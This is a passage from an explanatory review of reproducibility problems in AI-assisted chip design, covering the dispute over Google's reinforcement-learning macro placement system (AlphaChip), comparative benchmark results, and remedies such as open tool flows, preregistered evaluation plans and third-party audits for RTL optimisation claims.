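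Models with downloadable weights, such as TTT-RTL's Qwen3-8B and RTLScout's GLM 5.2, remove much of this difficulty because a group can keep a copy. But the model is only part of the system. RTLRewriter also uses a retrieval database, which Yao and colleagues built with considerable manual effort and did not describe in detail for lack of space, so even an archived copy of GPT-4V would not be enough to rerun RTLRewriter.

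### The dispute over Google's chip-layout system

The best-known dispute about reproducibility in chip design concerns macro placement, the step that positions large ready-made blocks such as memories. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program is rewarded for good results, could do this in under six hours. They described its layouts as "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers in power, performance and area. They also reported that it beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse.

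The researchers promised to share the code on reasonable request, and Google published a version called Circuit Training in January 2022. According to the assessment, neither the code nor the data was fully available even in November 2025. The program that calculates the score the system optimises was supplied only in compiled form, so others could run it but not read it, and had to reverse-engineer it. The published code also differed from the *Nature* description. For example, the paper related blocks by the number of registers between them, while the code used only direct connections.

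A 2022 study inside Google concluded that well-implemented simulated annealing did better than the new system. The team behind the assessment reported similar findings in an earlier conference paper. In 2024, the *Nature* researchers published an addendum, and Google released a trained version of the system under the name AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues, from the original team, also criticised the conference paper. As the assessment summarises their reply, they objected that the repeat:

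- had not gone through peer review
- left out pre-training, in which the system first practises on other designs
- included training runs that might not have converged
- used 45 and 12 nm processes, although Google's chip used 7 nm
- had too little computing power

The updated experiments address most of these points. The team started from Google's trained weights, raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, allowed twice the recommended number of training iterations and added a 7 nm research library. On Google's own public test circuit, their runs scored better than Google's reference run, which is good evidence that they used the system correctly.

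They then compared the methods on three designs, each in three cell libraries. Simulated annealing had the best score in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip, trained either way, in the other three. These are the results for one of them, a four-core BlackParrot processor in the 45 nm library:

| Method | Search score (lower is better) | Wire length, relative to AlphaChip | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
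|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 0.87 | −3,013 | 896 |
| AlphaChip, from Google's weights | 0.970 | 1.00 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Cadence's placement tool | 1.024 | 0.70 | −356 | 2.6 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 0.81 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Human engineers | 1.263 | 0.78 | −322 | – |

(The CPU-hours count each graphics processor as ten CPUs.)

Ranking the layouts by search score nearly reverses their ranking by final timing. Annealing has the best score but the worst timing, and the opposite is true of the human layout. Across all nine cases, AlphaChip had better total negative slack than annealing in six, while annealing had shorter wires in seven. The assessment's conclusion that annealing is superior therefore depends on which measure matters. The comparison with human engineers is stronger evidence against the original claim, because on the two larger designs the engineers' layouts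 beat AlphaChip's on the final measures in five of six cases.

The pre-training objection is still partly open. Because of the cost, the team tried its own pre-training only on the smallest design, and the result scored worse than Google's released weights in all three libraries. More pre-training on Google's private designs might help further, but outsiders can't test this. The evidence shows that the released system doesn't reliably beat good alternatives on public designs, but not how well the internal version worked on Google's chips in 2021.

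### Which lessons apply to RTL?

If a group working on RTL optimisation keeps part of its evaluation private, such as its scoring code, others may spend years arguing about whether they have rebuilt it correctly. The results also support measuring the final circuits with tools that the search didn't use for its score, because an RTL system that optimises a Yosys estimate can have the same problem as the annealing run in the table.

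Baselines need as much effort as the new system. The team raised its own annealing program's scores by up to 26%, using a quarter of the processor threads, by periodically copying the best layouts over the weaker ones. For RTL, ordinary prompting or a conventional optimiser should get the same budget and tuning as the proposed system.

The arguments about convergence and training hardware matter less for RTL, since most RTL systems leave the language model unchanged (TTT-RTL is an exception). RTL gains are also easier to check individually. A macro placement is useful only with the netlist and a suitable library, whereas a group can synthesise a rewritten adder with a free tool and prove it equivalent to the original. If both circuits are published, another group could settle a dispute about them in an afternoon, even if nobody could rerun the search.

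A gain reported by an RTL group that used a hosted language model is in one respect harder to repeat than Google's results were, because the group can't release the model's weights. Google eventually released trained weights for its system, which let critics answer the objection that their tests had started from scratch.

### Remedies in use

**Open tool flows** let anyone run the same steps, provided the tool versions are fixed. Hou and Pan's clean rerun reproduced all 290 decisions about the public circuits. The macro-placement team replaced the exponential function in its annealing program with a table of stored values and packaged the software with its environment. The program then gave identical results on every Intel and AMD processor the team tested. Exact repetition rules out some mistakes in running an experiment, but if a weak synthesis tool such as Yosys exaggerates a saving, every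 rerun will exaggerate it by the same amount.

**Released netlists and reports** help groups that lack the commercial tool. With the netlist and an open cell library, they can add up the cell areas and run a free timing program such as OpenSTA. This checks the area and gives an independent estimate of the timing of the tool's circuit. These checks don't show whether the original circuit was synthesised with equally good settings, so the scripts for both versions should accompany the netlists.

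**Evaluation plans fixed in advance** stop researchers from choosing the test after seeing the results. For the controlled part of their audit, Hou and Pan set the circuits, the tests and the analysis before the main run. They recorded checksums for 53 files so that any later change could be detected, and they allowed no repairs or substitutions. They also specified that the result would count against their claim unless the cell count favoured a faulty circuit in at least two of the three groups of designs. They later ran an analysis that ignored small savings and labelled it exploratory.

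A similar plan for an RTL optimiser would specify the circuits, clock periods, budget, number of runs and averaging method before the search begins. That would prevent most of the selective reporting described earlier. It wouldn't correct a bad choice of circuits or a testbench that misses faults. In Hou and Pan's controlled study, the same researchers wrote the circuits, the faults and the tests, and freezing the files didn't make those choices independent.

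**Third-party measurement inside a company** is the most practical option for private designs. The 2022 Google study came close to this. Its researchers could use an internal version of the system that outsiders didn't have, but they also worked for Google. Shan and colleagues were outsiders who tested OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, but they measured its speed, not the saving from the rewritten RTL.

Synopsys' tools checked the rewrites of AMD's blocks, but the companies chose the settings and which results to publish. An outside engineer could instead synthesise the original and rewritten blocks on AMD's computers, run the equivalence check and publish only the ratios of their area, power and delay. AMD's code and the manufacturer's library would stay confidential.

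Such an audit could confirm the 14% and show what it measures. To estimate a typical gain, the auditor would also have to choose the blocks or see every block AMD tried the models on. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, because they couldn't repeat the measurement.
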